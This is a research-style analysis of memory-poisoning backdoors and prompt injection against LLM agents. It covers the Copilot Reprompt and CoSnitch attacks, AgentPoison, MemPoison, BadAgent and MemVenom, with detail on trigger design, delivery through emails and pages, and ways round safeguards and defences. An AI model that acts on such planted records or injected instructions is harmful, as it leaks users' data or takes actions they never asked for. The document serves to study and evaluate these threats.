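- Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. One click submitted a prompt in the victim's logged-in session. The prompt told Copilot to contact the attacker's server, which replied with further instructions based on Copilot's earlier answers. Copilot had a safeguard against leaking data in web requests, but it covered only the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) dates the fix to January 2026.
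- SearchLeak used a similar link against Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it could extract emails, security codes and files. Microsoft rated the flaw as critical and fixed it.
- Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another one-click attack on Copilot Personal, which could search the victim's connected email, calendar and files. It continued even if the victim closed the tab at once. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026.

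Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used CoSnitch in a real attack. It found a separate way to write to Copilot's memory through a web page. It claims that a stored instruction could wait for a trigger, but it describes no test in which a link supplied that trigger.

A memory backdoor may have some use for an attacker who can fill in the user's prompt box but cannot submit the prompt. In the Reprompt attack, the link filled in the prompt and submitted it. By the time of CoSnitch, the same part of the link only filled in the box, and the researchers needed an undocumented setting to submit the prompt without the user pressing Enter. A user who has to press Enter can read the prompt first. An order to search the inbox for passwords would probably alarm them, while a strange phrase in a request for a summary might not. Showing users both kinds of prompt and counting how many they submit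 would test this.

### If the attacker controls the query, is the backdoor redundant?

In all of these demonstrations the attacker asked for the data directly, which suggests a serious objection to memory backdoors that need the attacker to supply the trigger:

1. Such a backdoor works only if the attacker can get text into the query.
2. An attacker who can insert a trigger can insert a harmful instruction instead.
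3. The agent will obey the instruction at least as reliably as it will act on the poisoned record.
4. The instruction is no easier to detect or block than the trigger and the record.
5. The poisoned record therefore adds nothing except the work of planting it and the risk that someone finds it.

The first premise is true by definition when the attacker supplies the trigger, but it is false for natural triggers, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

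The second premise holds for a malicious extension, a compromised chat app and a link that submits its own prompt, because each can insert any text. According to Varonis, once the CoSnitch link can run a prompt, the attacker can choose what the prompt does. A relay can replace the response without altering the prompt.

BadChain supports the third premise because its backdoor works without external memory. An attacker who fully controls an agent's query could probably make AgentPoison's records work without memory too, by pasting them into the query as examples. The premise is still an empirical claim, and models do refuse harmful instructions. Xiang and colleagues compared BadChain with two other backdoor attacks, neither of which was a plain instruction, so their results don't show whether a backdoor or a plain instruction would work better.

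The case against the objection therefore rests mainly on the second and fourth premises, and there are three replies to consider.

#### A short trigger may pass a filter

A filter that blocks requests to delete patient data may let two unrelated words through. AgentPoison's results with a perplexity filter partly support this, but its results with rewritten requests are evidence against it for the health-record agent. Xiang and colleagues thought spelling checks might remove triggers made of random characters, so they also used a language model to generate rare phrases of two to five real words.

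How strict must the filter be before the backdoor becomes the better choice? With the invented rates used earlier, a backdoor whose trigger always passes the filter succeeds 43% of the time. Let $f$ be the chance that a direct instruction passes the filter and $o$ the chance that the agent obeys it. The backdoor is better only if

$$f\cdot o<0.432$$

If the agent obeys 90% of the instructions that reach it, $f$ must be below 0.48, so the filter has to stop more than half of the attacker's instructions. Many filters may well stop that share of crude instructions. But attackers can reword them, and in Reprompt a request to repeat each step was enough to defeat Copilot's safeguard.

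The reply holds when the defence inspects the incoming query but not the retrieved records or the resulting action. A check on the action, such as asking a person to confirm each deletion, works equally well against a trigger and a direct instruction. The reply does not apply to a relay, which can alter the response after any filter on the query has run.

#### The payload may be large or prepared earlier

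A poisoned record can contain a long plan, several worked examples or code that would look suspicious in a query. The attacker can write it in advance, test it on a similar agent and later activate it with a few words.

This is an advantage only if the attacker cannot deliver the same material at query time. An extension or a compromised app can insert as much text as the agent accepts. A link has less room, but Reprompt got around this by having Copilot fetch further instructions from the attacker's server. Those instructions could change in response to Copilot's answers, whereas a record written weeks earlier cannot. The reply therefore holds when the attacker can add only a little text to the query and the agent with the poisoned memory cannot fetch outside content, or can fetch it only from approved sites. It may also hold if the agent trusts stored examples more than examples in the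 request, as in the office assistant case.

#### Control may be brief or limited to a few words

Brief control and narrow control are different problems for an attacker, and brief control is a weaker reason to use a triggered backdoor than it first appears. Someone who hijacks an account for an hour can plant a record that outlasts their access. Varonis notes that an entry in Copilot's memory survives a password change and even device re-enrolment. But once the attacker has lost access, they can no longer type the trigger. Either the victim must supply it, which makes it a natural trigger, or the attacker must find another way into a later query. An attacker who regains access could give the harmful instruction directly.

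An attacker who has only brief control therefore has more reason to use a backdoor if that control comes at the planting stage and the trigger will arrive without the attacker's help. A backdoor is also more useful if the harm is possible only later, when the attacker expects to have much weaker access, such as a link that the victim must read and submit.

A better reason to use a backdoor is that the attacker may control only a few words of the query. For example, an app might build each query from a template and copy a customer's name into it. An attacker who registers as a customer can then choose a few words in every query about that account. The name field may be too short for a detailed instruction, and the app may reject a name that contains commands, but AgentPoison's two-word health-record trigger would fit. In that case, the attacker can insert a trigger but not a useful instruction.

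The template also determines where the trigger appears, which can affect whether the attack succeeds. BadChain's poisoned examples had the trigger at the end of the question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the attack on GPT-4 succeeded 97% of the time when the trigger was also at the end of the user's question, but only 6% of the time when it was in the middle and 10% when it was at the beginning. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, the position made almost no difference. These tests involved no retrieval, so they measure only whether the model responds to a trigger it has already received. For a memory backdoor, the attacker's few words must also shift the vector of the whole query far enough to retrieve the poisoned record, which is likely to be harder when the rest of the template is long.

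## Can the trigger arrive in content the agent reads?

A trigger can arrive in content the agent reads, but in most designs it works only if the agent uses that content when it searches its memory. An attacker could put the trigger in a web page, an email, a shared document or a tool's output, so the user would not have to type it. Wang and colleagues propose this route for MemPoison, with the trigger hidden in content that the user asks the agent to browse or summarise. But an agent can read a page without comparing its words with the memory, in which case the trigger retrieves nothing.

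The chance that the trigger reaches the retrieval query therefore has two parts. Write $O$ for the event that the agent reads content containing the trigger. If the trigger has no other way in, then

$$P(T\mid W)=P(O\mid W)\cdot P(T\mid O,W)$$

The first factor depends on what the attacker can deliver to the agent, and the second on how the developer has the agent build its retrieval query.

### Three ways to build the retrieval query

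Suppose the office agent from the earlier invoice example already has the poisoned record in its memory. A supplier's invoice arrives by email with the trigger in the footer, and the user asks the agent to deal with the new invoice.

#### One search with the user's words

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, describe this design with a single formula:

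$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's prompt in session $t$, $M_{t-1}$ is the memory after the previous session, $\rho$ is the retrieval method and $c_t$ is what the agent retrieves. The agent adds $c_t$ to the request before reasoning. The benchmark runs five memory systems this way, although they store information very differently. The agents in *MemoryGraft* (2025) and in the GhostWriter attack from *When Agents Remember Too Much* also use the user's request to determine what to retrieve.

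In the invoice example, the agent searches its memory before it opens the email. It compares only the user's sentence with its memory and retrieves the benign record. It then reads the trigger but does not search again, so $P(T\mid O,W)$ is zero however well the attacker designed the trigger.

There are two likely exceptions. First, the front end may copy the email into the prompt, for instance when the user clicks a button to summarise it, which makes the email's text part of $x_t$. Second, the agent may place every stored memory in the context instead of searching. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes this as ChatGPT's method and compares it with two other ways of bringing memories into a conversation, similarity search and selection by a separate model. With every memory in the context, the poisoned record is already there when the agent opens the email. The model only has to connect the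 trigger with the record, so the record probably has to state when it applies.

#### A new search after each observation

A web agent may search its memory again whenever the page changes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemVenom*, tested a backdoor in agents of this kind. At each step $t$ the agent retrieves records $r_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$:

$$r_t=\mathcal{R}(o_t,\mathcal{M}),\qquad a_t=\pi(g_u,o_t,r_t)$$

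The observation $o_t$ is a screenshot of the current web page, $\mathcal{M}$ is the memory, and $g_u$ is the user's goal. The goal influences the action but not the memory search, so in this design the retrieval query comes entirely from the page.

The trigger in MemVenom is a small visual pattern. Zhang and colleagues optimised it much as AgentPoison optimises words. They then stored one screenshot containing the pattern in memory and linked it to the malicious goal.

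The tests covered three web agents, four models and four kinds of harm, including phishing and unauthorised payments. Retrieval succeeded more than 90% of the time in 47 of the 48 combinations, and 54% of the time in the other. Without the stored screenshot, the agents never retrieved the malicious goal. An adapted version of AgentPoison also had retrieval rates of 90% to 98% in the same kind of setup, so the result doesn't depend on one method of making triggers.

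The end-to-end success rates varied much more, from 23% to 99%. Each is almost exactly the retrieval rate multiplied by the action rate. Zhang and colleagues also report a 94% action rate for the version whose malicious goal the agents never retrieved, so they probably measured action separately by giving the agents the record. If so, the end-to-end rates are estimates rather than counts of complete attacks.

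MemVenom is direct evidence that a trigger in an observation can activate a poisoned record, but it doesn't show how the trigger gets onto the page. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can access only the memory, yet their test software draws the trigger in a fixed region of each screenshot. A real attacker would need their own website, an advertisement or an uploaded picture on a page that the agent visits. Scrolling could also move the trigger within the screenshot or out of it.

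In the invoice example, the agent opens the email and searches its memory again, using the email's text as the query. The query now includes the footer, so the poisoned record may well score highest if the email is short.

#### A query that the model writes

Many agents treat memory or a document store as a tool, and the model decides what to search for. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues found that agents searching a store of emails often rewrote the user's question, sometimes until it had little in common with the original. The researchers tested a simple attack that copies the user's expected question into a malicious email so that a search for that question will find it. The rewriting made this attack less reliable. In four of the five tasks they gave to a GPT-4o agent or team of agents, the email always reached the top five results, but in the fifth it did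 so only 56% of the time.

When a model writes its own memory search based on an email, it is unlikely to include an odd phrase from the footer. If the email contains an invoice, the model would probably search for something like "past invoices from this supplier". The trigger has a better chance of being included if it looks like something worth looking up, such as a project name or a reference number. The email could also tell the agent to search its memory for the trigger, but that instruction would itself be a prompt injection.

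The table follows the same invoice through all three designs, with invented scores.

| Design | Retrieval query | Benign record | Poisoned record | Agent retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search with the user's words | User's request | 0.80 | 0.35 | benign record |
| New search after each observation | Text of a short email with the trigger | 0.45 | 0.92 | poisoned record |
| Model writes the query and omits the trigger | Past invoices from the supplier | 0.83 | 0.33 | benign record |
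| Model writes the query and copies the trigger | The same query with the trigger as a reference | 0.50 | 0.88 | poisoned record |

### How the trigger gets lost

A trigger that works in a one-line request may fail in a long email, because the embedder makes one vector for the whole text. Suppose that $n$ ordinary words all point in one direction in the vector space, towards the benign record. The trigger has $m$ words pointing at right angles to them, towards the poisoned record, and each of these pulls $s$ times as hard as an ordinary word. If the embedder simply adds up the pulls, the scores are

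$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{poisoned}}=\frac{ms}{\sqrt{(ms)^2+n^2}},\qquad \mathrm{sim}_{\text{benign}}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{(ms)^2+n^2}}$$

If each word of a five-word trigger carries ten times the weight of an ordinary word, the poisoned record outscores the benign one only when the email has fewer than 50 other words. With 20 other words, the poisoned record scores 0.93 and the benign one 0.37. With 500, the poisoned record scores 0.10 and the benign one more than 0.99.

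Real embedders are more complicated, but Chang and colleagues note that many pool information from all the tokens in a text. They put their optimised tokens in the stored document rather than the query, but cosine similarity doesn't depend on which text is the query, so their tests are a rough guide here. A ten-token prefix raised some unrelated texts' similarity to a query from about −0.1 to as high as 0.76, so optimised tokens can increase similarity much more than ordinary ones. However, their main malicious text was only about 60 words long, and a web page may have thousands.

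The trigger's position in the text can matter too. Chang and colleagues tested eight embedders, and most still retrieved the malicious text more than half the time when the prefix wasn't at the beginning. With OpenAI's embedder, the rate fell from about 80% to almost zero when they moved the prefix to position 20. When they scattered the tokens through the text, five of the embedders still retrieved it about 80% of the time or more, but the rate for OpenAI's fell to 6%. An attacker can optimise for a different position, but has to know where the trigger will appear in the agent's query.

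Embedders also have length limits. Contriever, one of those Chang and colleagues tested, accepts at most 512 tokens. If the software cuts off the rest, a trigger at the bottom of a long page has no effect on the vector. If the software instead splits the page into passages and searches with each, the trigger would strongly affect the search, because it would dominate the short passage containing it.

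Some agents summarise what they read before they search, and the summary can leave out the trigger. Rephrasing the whole request probably also removed AgentPoison's health-record trigger.

In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in tool poisoning, where an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. They used such a description to instruct agents to use a malicious tool whenever corrupted text appeared. They then put corrupted text in one tool result during a 20-round task and varied the round. For most models, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero as the text appeared later in the task. For one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate rose from zero to about 90% when the researchers started its reasoning with a few words acknowledging the corrupted text.

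The trigger had been in the model's context, but the model had not mentioned it. A model that doesn't mention a trigger in its reasoning is also unlikely to copy it into a memory search. This evidence is indirect because the experiment involved no memory retrieval. Newer models may also notice triggers more often. Zhou and colleagues also designed triggers that models were more likely to mention, so an attacker may be able to partly overcome this problem.

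### Precedents from backdoors in model weights

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) had already put triggers in an agent's environment in *BadAgent*, but the backdoors were trained into the model's weights. They trained models on examples that paired a trigger with a harmful action, and they assume that victims download the weights and use them in an agent, perhaps after further training. The attacker either types the trigger into the agent (the active attack) or hides it in the agent's environment (the passive attack).

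BadAgent covers three tasks, each tested with three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters and two training methods. An operating-system agent received the trigger in a typed command, then downloaded and ran a malicious file. A web-navigation agent found the trigger in an invisible button on a page and clicked the button. A shopping agent found the trigger in a product listing and bought the product.

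| Task | Where the trigger was | Success with the trigger | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Typed command | 85–100% | 0% |
| Web navigation | Web page | 91–100% | 0% |
| Web shopping | Product listing | 94–100% | 0% |

The passive attacks worked at least as well as the active one, although differences between the tasks could explain this. Further training on clean data did little to remove the backdoor. The attacks' success rate stayed at 90% or more in the two tasks where the researchers tried this training, operating system and shopping.

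*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compares a trigger in the user's request with a trigger in the content the agent reads, using online shopping as the task. In the query attack, a request for sneakers made the agent search only for Adidas products. In the observation attack, the agent searched normally, but if Adidas sneakers appeared in the results, it bought them without considering whether others were better. The researchers trained Llama 2 on different numbers of poisoned examples and tested each version on 100 requests.

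| Poisoned training examples | Success with the trigger in the query | Success with the trigger in the observation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

Yang, Bi and colleagues conclude that a trigger in an observation is harder for a model to detect and respond to. The data support this, but the two attacks also required different behaviour, so the trigger's position may not explain the whole gap. Models without a backdoor met the criteria for a successful observation attack in 7% to 9% of tests, presumably because they sometimes chose Adidas on its merits.

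For the observation attack, the researchers kept only test requests for which a normal search returned Adidas products, because the attack could not succeed otherwise. This is reasonable for measuring the model's response, but it makes the 78% a conditional success rate, with $P(O)$ set to 1. BadAgent's rates are conditional in the same way.

These results do not carry over directly to memory backdoors, because a trained backdoor needs no retrieval. Training has already linked the trigger to the harmful action in the weights, so the model can respond as soon as the trigger appears anywhere in its context. In a memory backdoor, that link is in a record that may never enter the context. If an agent searches its memory only once, using the user's words, a trigger on a page it reads will not retrieve the record. The closest match to a trained backdoor is an agent that keeps every memory in its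 context, but even then the link is only in the record, and the model has not been trained to respond to the trigger.

### The content itself may have to be found

Agents often find emails and documents through a search, so that search may have to return the content with the trigger before the agent can read it. Chang and colleagues call retrieval the bottleneck of indirect prompt injection for this reason. They criticise earlier experiments for placing the malicious text where the agent was certain to read it, for example in the latest email when the user asks for the latest email. They also object to tests that require optimised trigger tokens in the user's query, as AgentPoison does.

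To measure the problem, the researchers used 11 collections from BEIR, a standard set of tests for search systems. The collections covered subjects such as finance, medicine and fact checking, and ranged from about 26,000 documents to 8.8 million. For each of 100 ordinary questions per collection, they added one malicious text and checked whether it reached the top five results. Without optimisation, the malicious text never reached the top five in any collection.

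Adding a short prefix to the malicious text made it more likely to be retrieved. The researchers generated many random prefixes, kept those that moved the text's vector closest to the question's, and used them to generate better ones. They needed only the vectors the embedder returned, not access to its internals, and the process cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedder. In seven of the 11 collections, a prefix of five to ten tokens was enough for nearly perfect retrieval. Harder collections needed about 15 tokens, and their retrieval rates typically exceeded 80%.

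The size of the collection had no visible effect on success. Success depended instead on how well the clean documents matched the question, which Chang and colleagues measured by the similarity score of the fifth-best clean document. In MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, that score averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. An email about a subject common in the user's inbox therefore faces more competition than one about an unusual subject.

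Chang and colleagues call their prefix a "trigger fragment", but it sits in the stored text, and the user's ordinary question activates it. The attacker has to predict that question but doesn't have to insert anything into it, so the prefix is not a trigger in the sense used for memory backdoors.

These results show that an attacker can get the agent to retrieve an email without controlling the user's query, if the attacker can guess the question and knows the embedder or a similar one. But a memory backdoor triggered by email may need two successful searches, one that finds the email and another that finds the poisoned record. The prefix that gets the email retrieved takes up part of its text, which may dilute the trigger in the second search.

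### A second delivery, or an item the victim reopens

An attacker who puts the trigger in outside content must get it to the agent after the poisoned record is in memory and while the agent is doing a task in which that record can cause harm. In MemoryDojo's formal model, for example, the agent writes to memory only when a session ends, so a record from one session can have no effect until the next.

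Email is the easiest way to deliver the trigger because anyone who knows the address can send one. An attacker posing as a supplier could plant the record in March and put the trigger in April's invoice. Sending the trigger repeatedly would improve the chances of activating the backdoor, but the victim would also be more likely to notice the emails. A web page is less convenient because the attacker has to wait for the agent to visit.

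An attacker can instead place the trigger once in something the victim will open again, such as a shared project document, a team wiki page or a recurring calendar entry. The attacker then needs no access on the day of the harm and doesn't need to know the date in advance. But the trigger arrives every time the agent opens the item, including when someone is watching closely. An item tied to one kind of task, such as a payment template, would be more selective.

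Either way, the redundancy objection applies again, because an attacker who can put a trigger in an email or document could put the full instruction there instead. The objection is stronger here than it was for an attacker who controls the query. A model can follow an instruction as soon as it reads it, however the agent searches its memory, but a trigger has no effect until the agent includes it in a memory search.

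The invented rates from the first section show how much this matters. Assume that the trigger-bearing email reaches the agent and that the trigger enters the retrieval query half the time. The backdoor then succeeds in $0.432\times 0.5$, or about 22%, of attempts. With $f$ again as the chance that a full instruction passes any filter and $o$ as the chance that the agent obeys it, the backdoor is better only if

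$$f\cdot o<0.216$$

For the backdoor to succeed more often than direct instructions, the filter and the model's own caution would together have to stop nearly four out of five of those instructions. If the agent searches its memory only once, using the user's words, the backdoor never succeeds, so direct instructions are better if they ever work.

Chang and colleagues gave agents malicious instructions directly, so the attack didn't depend on retrieval. A single GPT-4o agent emailed a phishing link to all the user's contacts in every run, but ran malicious code in only 2% of runs. A team of agents using the same model ran the code in 58% of runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but they show that the success of direct injection can depend heavily on the kind of harm attempted.

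A memory backdoor might help an attacker with the second kind, if the model is more likely to follow its own past experience than an email from a stranger. The earlier exceptions for short inputs and for filters that catch instructions also apply here. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues compared the two methods. A simple test would be to send the same agent two versions of an email, one with the full instruction and one with only a trigger for a record already in memory, and count how often each caused the harm.

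## What must the attacker know about the memory system?

An attacker who can plant a record and later deliver its trigger may still fail, because many memory systems rewrite what they store. Suppose the attacker sends a text $x$ and the system stores a rewritten version, $\phi(x)$. The agent then compares a triggered request with the rewritten text, so retrieval depends on

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(q\oplus\tau,\;\phi(x)\big)$$

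AgentPoison ignores $\phi$. The search that Chen and colleagues use to find its trigger takes the embedder, the clusters of benign records and the target model as inputs, but nothing about how the memory changes text. That is reasonable if the attacker can edit the store directly. An attacker who can only talk to the agent must either know what $\phi$ does or write a text that survives most versions of it. Wang and colleagues took the second approach in MemPoison, their paper for the 2026 security conference CCS. (Gao and colleagues (2026) gave the same name to a separate benchmark.)

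### From conversation to stored record

Extraction means choosing which parts of a conversation to keep. *MemReader* (2026) describes it as selective compression, which involves judging what will be useful later and combining information from several turns. The instructions to the extracting model can be strict. One prompt in *PSD* (2026) allows at most five memories per conversation segment and excludes greetings, thanks and most questions. Another, in *DimMem* (2026), requires each memory's main text to be one complete sentence that makes sense by itself. A string of odd words at the end of a message is neither a useful fact nor part of a sentence, so it is unlikely to be stored under either prompt.

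The three systems that Wang and colleagues attacked work differently:

- A-Mem turns each interaction into a note with keywords, tags and a short description, and embeds all of this text together. It can revise the descriptions of older notes when a related one arrives.
- LangMem has a language model extract facts as free text or into fixed fields, and lets it update or delete existing entries.
- Mem0 extracts facts from the latest exchange, using a summary of the conversation and some recent messages as context. A model then compares each fact with similar entries and adds it, updates or deletes an entry, or does nothing.

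### Why a name survives rewriting

Before designing the attack, Wang and colleagues measured which words survive paraphrasing. They took 1,000 sentences of 20 to 25 tokens from LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, and had GPT-4o-mini reword each one without changing the facts. They then counted the words that remained unchanged.

| Kind of word | Share kept unchanged |
|---|---|
| Nouns in names | 85% |
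| Other nouns | 60% |
| Adverbs | 36% |
| Adjectives | 28% |
| Verbs | 10% |

A paraphraser can replace "bought" with "purchased" and keep the meaning, but a person's name has no synonym. If the paraphraser kept or changed each word independently, a three-word name would stay intact 61% of the time, compared with 22% for three ordinary nouns and 2% for three adjectives. The true figure for names may well be higher, since a model is likely to keep or drop a name as a whole.

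This is good evidence about paraphrasing, but it doesn't cover everything a memory system does. The prompt instructed GPT-4o-mini to preserve every fact, whereas an extraction prompt like the one in *PSD* instructs the model to discard most of them. A name that would survive rewording can still be lost if the model doesn't select the sentence containing it for storage.

### Why the trigger must be part of the fact

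If a user mentions that Marlow Hall closes at six, the model that extracts memories has to keep the name, because "closes at six" is useless without it. If the user instead says "Marlow Hall" and then, separately, that the shop closes at six, the model can store the closing time alone or make two records.

If a poisoned text merely places the trigger beside the payload, the system can split the text in the same way, and a triggered query then retrieves only the harmless half. Wang and colleagues call their solution a semantic relational bridge. They have GPT-4 write one sentence in which the trigger is the subject or object of the harmful claim, so that removing the trigger would leave the claim incomplete.

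Memory designers want their systems to preserve this kind of sentence. The consolidation prompt in *Use and Disuse* (2026), for example, allows accounts of past events to grow vaguer over time but requires the model to keep every identifying detail and stated relation in its knowledge. An agent that lost such details would be a poor assistant, so developers can't simply remove the property that MemPoison exploits.

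### How the attack chooses its trigger

The attacker runs the search offline with two local models. One is a surrogate embedder, a stand-in for the embedder that the victim's agent uses. The other is a named-entity recogniser, which labels the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Starting from a plausible name, the program uses the recogniser to propose replacement tokens that keep the trigger name-like. It then picks the replacement with the lowest value of

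$$L_{\mathrm{sem}}=\beta L_{\mathrm{conc}}+\gamma L_{\mathrm{iso}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{conc}}$ draws triggered texts together and $L_{\mathrm{iso}}$ keeps them away from benign records, similar to AgentPoison's compactness and uniqueness losses. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between terms. The bridge and the resemblance to a name are new.

In tests on Mem0, Wang and colleagues removed each element in turn. The table gives the share of triggered questions for which the agent's answer followed the payload.

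| Version of the attack | Personal agent | Medical agent | Financial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| No bridge between trigger and payload | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger not optimised to resemble a name | 68% | 36% | 62% |
| Triggered texts not drawn together | 54% | 30% | 21% |
| Triggered texts not kept apart from benign ones | 75% | 62% | 32% |

Only the bridge is essential. Without the resemblance to a name, the record still entered memory in 82% to 92% of attempts, but the rewritten trigger matched the one in the query less closely.

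The trigger's length also matters, and three tokens worked best on the personal agent. A single token usually got into memory but was too weak to control retrieval, while the extracting model more often shortened or reworded triggers of four or five tokens.

### Success against systems that rewrite

In the main tests, the attacker had one conversational turn to plant one record. Wang and colleagues then asked each agent 100 test questions and averaged the results over five runs. They compared MemPoison with AgentPoison, MINJA and a simple attack that joins MemPoison's trigger to the payload without a bridge. Each cell gives the lowest and highest success rates among the personal, medical and financial agents.

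| Attack | Plain storage | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and payload joined | 48–91% | 10–18% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 43–72% | 6–31% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 11–26% | 1–3% | 3–14% |
| MemPoison | 92–99% | 89–90% | 77–83% | 91–95% |

The abstract's "up to 0.95" refers to Mem0 and the personal agent. Accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed within about four percentage points of the unattacked agents' accuracy.

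The comparison puts AgentPoison at a slight disadvantage because AgentPoison assumes direct access to the store, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt it. Still, the comparison shows that attacks that work on plain storage can fail almost completely once a model rewrites the text.

The A-Mem results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues say that an A-Mem note keeps the content of the interaction alongside the generated keywords and tags. *MemSecBench* (2026) includes a case consistent with this, in which A-Mem stored the text of a poisoned rule along with the fields it adds, and a later search retrieved it. Yet the simple joined attack got both its parts into A-Mem in only 18% to 37% of attempts, less often than into LangMem or Mem0. Something in the test pipeline may have shortened the text before A-Mem received it.

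The test prompt probably also raised the success rates. It told each agent to answer only from the retrieved memories and to say "I don't know" if they didn't contain the answer. An agent that can't use outside knowledge has no good way to reject a false memory. An attack counted as a success when GPT-4o, with human checks, judged that the answer expressed the payload's claim or instruction. The agents didn't have to move money or delete a file, so the 95% rate doesn't measure how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action.

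### Who supplied the trigger?

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can interact with the agent but cannot edit its memory. They propose planting the record by talking to the agent or by putting the text in outside content that the agent reads. They propose activating it by hiding the trigger in outside content or by submitting a query that includes the trigger.

The MemPoison experiments cover only part of this. Wang and colleagues planted the backdoor through conversation, and they report no test of planting it through documents, web pages or code repositories, which *Hidden in Memory* studies. To activate the backdoor, they added the trigger to the test questions. This reproduces an attacker typing the trigger, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could reach a victim's session or persuade a victim to use the phrase.

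The tests also did not include a trigger hidden in a page or email. Such a trigger would probably have failed in this setup, because the agents searched memory with the question itself.

The published rates therefore apply only when the trigger is present, but they seem to include cases where planting failed, since the retrieval rate never exceeds the planting rate.

### The test on Hermes

Wang and colleagues used only the ordinary chat interface of Hermes, a popular open-source agent with long-term memory. They presented a harmful medical recommendation, along with the trigger, as the user's own preference. They then opened a new session and asked medical questions containing the trigger.

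| Model running Hermes | Record planted | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-r1, Kimi-k2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 12% |

This is the strongest evidence that the attack works outside a purpose-built test agent, because Hermes handled the storage and retrieval itself. However, the researchers acted as both attacker and victim.

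Wang and colleagues attribute the low rates for Claude Opus 4.6 to safety training, which they think helps the model recognise and refuse harmful content before it reaches memory. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model let the record into memory in 92% of attempts in their controlled test. Perhaps the model has a reason to question dangerous medical advice when it is talking with a user, but not when it is prompted only to extract facts. If so, the way the developer sets up the agent to write to memory may matter as much as the choice of model.

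### Filters and deliberate rewriting

The researchers also tested two defences. The first used GPT-2, a small language model, to filter candidate records by perplexity. At the strictest setting, MemPoison's success rate fell to 40%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 71% because the filter also blocked benign records. At a looser setting, accuracy recovered to 85%, but the attack's success rate rose to 87%.

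The second defence paraphrased both the records before storage and the queries before retrieval. It reduced AgentPoison's success rate to zero, but MemPoison still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time, depending on the paraphrasing model. The paraphraser was instructed to keep all factual information, so it probably left names unchanged. Wang and colleagues didn't test a defence that looks for unfamiliar names attached to unusual advice.

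The simple joined attack succeeded 59% of the time with the loosest perplexity filter, although it never succeeded on Mem0 with no filter. A filter shouldn't make an attack more successful, so the defence tests probably used plain storage, where the joined attack had succeeded 91% of the time on the personal agent. If so, the tests don't show how well either defence works alongside a memory system that already extracts and rewrites what it stores.

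### What a surrogate embedder can replace

Wang and colleagues used MiniLM, a small open embedder, as the attacker's surrogate, and the victim's agent also used MiniLM by default. The 95% result therefore comes from a test in which the attacker in effect had the victim's exact embedder, which the attack doesn't formally require.

A separate test on the personal agent used each of eight open embedders in turn as the surrogate and as the target. Triggers transferred well between many pairs, which agrees with AgentPoison's transfer results. They transferred worst to aMPNet, which is based on the MPNet model.

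Wang and colleagues offer anisotropy as the explanation, meaning the tendency of some embedders to place all texts in a narrow region of the vector space. In such an embedder, even two random texts get a high similarity score, and a few vectors can end up close to very many others. The researchers scored 5,000 random pairs of texts with each embedder and found that the more anisotropic ones were generally easier to attack. However, eight embedders are too few to establish the cause. All eight are also fairly small, with at most 125 million parameters, so the test provides little evidence about the large commercial embedders that many companies rent.

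An attacker may therefore not need to know the exact embedder, but benefits from knowing what kind it is. A surrogate is also no help with parts of the retrieval score that don't come from an embedder. MemoryOS, a memory system that Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, attacked, groups past exchanges by topic and scores each group as

$$s=\lambda\cos\theta+(1-\lambda)J$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two texts' vectors, $J$ is the share of their combined keywords that they have in common, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. With $\lambda=0.5$, a poisoned group with a cosine of 0.9 and no shared keywords scores 0.45. A benign group with a cosine of 0.6 and half its keywords in common scores 0.55 and wins.

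Wang and colleagues accept that such hybrid retrieval might weaken MemPoison. It could also help the attack if the system extracts the name-like trigger as a keyword from both the record and the query. *EvolveMem* (2026) describes a system in which a record gains weight each time a new query mentions a name in the record. A record with a rare trigger would gain no weight this way until somebody used the trigger, while records about familiar people and places would keep gaining it. Only a test on such a system could show which effect is larger.

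### What the attacker still has to know or guess

An attacker with a well-designed trigger does not need to know K, the number of records the agent retrieves. With five poisoned records in memory, MemPoison succeeded every time, whatever the value of K. In the main tests, a single poisoned record among three was enough. Weaker attacks did best when K was about five, because any further records were benign and competed with the poisoned ones for the model's attention.

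MemPoison's attacker can't see the extraction prompt, so they have to guess the rewriting rules. They assume that the system keeps names and complete statements of fact, which was true of all three systems. This assumption could fail if a memory system accepts only certain kinds of fact, such as a customer's delivery preferences. The attacker would then need to know which kinds it accepts.

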